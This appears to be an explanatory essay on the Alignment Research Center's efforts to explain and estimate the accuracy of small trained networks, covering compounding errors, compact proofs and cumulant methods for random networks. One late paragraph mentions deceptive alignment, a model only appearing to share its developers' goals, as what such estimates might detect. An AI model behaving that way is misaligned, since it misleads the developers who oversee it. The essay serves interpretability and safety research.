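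ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 units that computes the maximum with each of the ten inputs left out in turn. It is 99% accurate, better than the trained network's 95.3%. But it doesn't explain how the trained network works, just as the Python programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted don't explain the networks they can replace. The trained network has only 16 units, and ARC could not match most of them to units of the hand-built one. Most of the eleven units outside the group of five have dense connections and no obvious role.

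### An error that repeats at every step

The invariant holds for the rounded weights, but the real ones are only close to whole numbers. Suppose that the two weights in the update of $a$ are 1.01 instead of 1:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.01\,(a + b)), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - b)$$

If the first input is 2 and the other nine are small, $b$ falls to 0 at the second step and $a$ grows by 1% at every step. By the end, the stored maximum is $2 \times 1.01^9 \approx 2.19$, about 9% too high. This error can change the answer. If the last input is 2.1 instead of a small number, the stored maximum is already 2.17 when it arrives, so $b$ stays at 0 and the pair does not detect that 2.1 is the new largest number.

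Predicting the accuracy requires calculating how often such errors change the answer. These errors also feed into the units that use $a$ and $b$, whose own weights are inexact. ARC has not dealt with the errors, which it notes become more significant for the more complex units. This is why it counts the 432-parameter network as unexplained, despite an almost complete account of five of its units. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling on this network.

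### Averages, worst cases and compact proofs

Unlike a worst-case proof, a mechanistic estimate gives an average over a chosen distribution of inputs. The estimate can be wrong, because it may rely on a false assumption that small errors behave like random noise. But it can describe networks for which the worst-case claim is false, such as the 432-parameter network, which fails to find the second-largest number in 4.7% of sequences.

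The analysis of the smallest network identifies the narrow regions of inputs where it goes wrong. The network can make a mistake only when its two inputs have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, and this analysis succeeds in combining them.

A third option is to prove a lower limit on the average accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers that output the largest of several whole numbers. Such a network has finitely many inputs, so the simplest proof is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and four positions it already takes about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights to cover many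 inputs at once.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. More faithful explanations of a network led to tighter bounds on its accuracy. This is good evidence that interpretability can help with guarantees, and proof length is one way to measure how much it helps. However, the networks were not recurrent, and each did a single simple task.

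The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation accounts for most of a weight matrix but leaves small differences with no visible pattern. A proof has to assume that these differences do the most harm possible at every stage, so the bound gets looser with each stage. An estimate can assume that they partly cancel, since nine independent errors of 1%, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 3% instead of 9%.

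This cancellation may be weaker in recurrent networks, because they use the same weights at every step. In the running maximum, the 1% error was in the same direction at all nine steps, so it added up to 9%. An estimate that treated the steps as independent would have underestimated the total error.

### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged other researchers to design a method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. Several readers have since analysed the network. One found that the activity of four units is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest inputs so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, but only about 95% on some subsets of the inputs. The reader had not examined most of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

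Another reader set every input except the largest two to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its errors on ordinary sequences seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any unit sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the densely connected units matter. The reader also found that the positions of the two largest inputs largely determine which units are on at each step. With a fixed on-off pattern the network is linear, so the remaining steps can be combined into a single matrix for each pair of positions. There are only 90 ordered pairs, far fewer than the full network's linear regions.

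This looks like the most promising lead, but it does not yet estimate the accuracy. The on-off patterns come from recorded runs, and a mechanistic estimate would require deriving them from the weights. It would also have to include the other eight inputs, since setting them to zero removes the errors that the estimate should include.

A reader commenting on Paul Christiano's post *Returning to ARC* (2026) made a stronger claim, to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, in perfect agreement with sampling. The code is private and the description is an AI-written summary, so outsiders can't check the claim. The perfect agreement is also a reason for doubt, because a sample of a million sequences has a typical error of about 0.0002, and an independent calculation would match it to six decimal places at most about once in 500 attempts. Unless the sample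 was far larger, the calculation may have reused the sampled sequences, in which case it would not be a deduction from the weights.

In the same discussion, a reply on ARC's behalf described explaining the AlgZoo networks as something that "would be a huge milestone for us".

### Estimates for random networks

ARC regards the unit-by-unit analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically. ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of a given feed-forward network over Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

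A single unit shows why this can work. If $x$ is a standard Gaussian number, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Ten thousand samples give the same number with a typical error of 0.006. For a whole network, the method carries a summary of the distribution of activity from layer to layer:

1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs. These are the first two orders of cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. Higher orders measure how far it departs from a Gaussian.
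2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the new cumulants with a series, keeping terms up to a chosen order $K$.
4. At the output, read off the means.

In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the best versions began to do worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough.

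The advantage is greatest for rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

The 432-parameter network lacks almost all the conditions that make this method work. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error shrinks like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is their width and $K$ is the order of the approximation. For four layers of 256 units, $L/n$ is 1/64, so each extra order would greatly reduce the error. Unrolled over ten steps, the recurrent network resembles ten layers of 16 units, for which $L/n$ is about 0.6 and each extra order would help much less. The network also reuses one weight matrix at every step, and that matrix is trained instead of random.

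Trained networks are harder to handle, because training gives the weights patterns that methods for random weights don't account for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training, and leave this to future work. ARC has started a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned for later rounds. Its partner AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

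### Is full understanding the right aim?

Many interpretability researchers doubt that it is worth trying to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work that they can test on practical problems. The small size of the AlgZoo networks supports their case. If a determined effort cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, a full explanation of a looped model such as Huginn, which has about eight million times as many, seems out of reach. Partial understanding has already been enough for some useful results. Researchers repaired most of a set of state-tracking networks by removing one term from the update, and Taufeeque and colleagues got the Sokoban network to play on larger boards once they knew where it stores its next move.

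ARC replies that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully must first be able to explain networks like these. This is a good argument against skipping the small cases. But safety may not require full understanding, because a guarantee may depend on only part of a network. For example, the proof that the one-bit memory keeps its bit needs only a closed region around the stored state.

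ARC's aim also differs from ordinary understanding, because it expects an algorithm to find explanations that people may not be able to read. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a reply for ARC gave the example of a chess program. A good explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, but it would not teach anyone chess or state in words what the program is trying to do. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, also from ARC, argues that good estimates for the most advanced models would make it possible to detect during training whether a model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' goals.

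Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The riskier of ARC's two main assumptions is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is probably false. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
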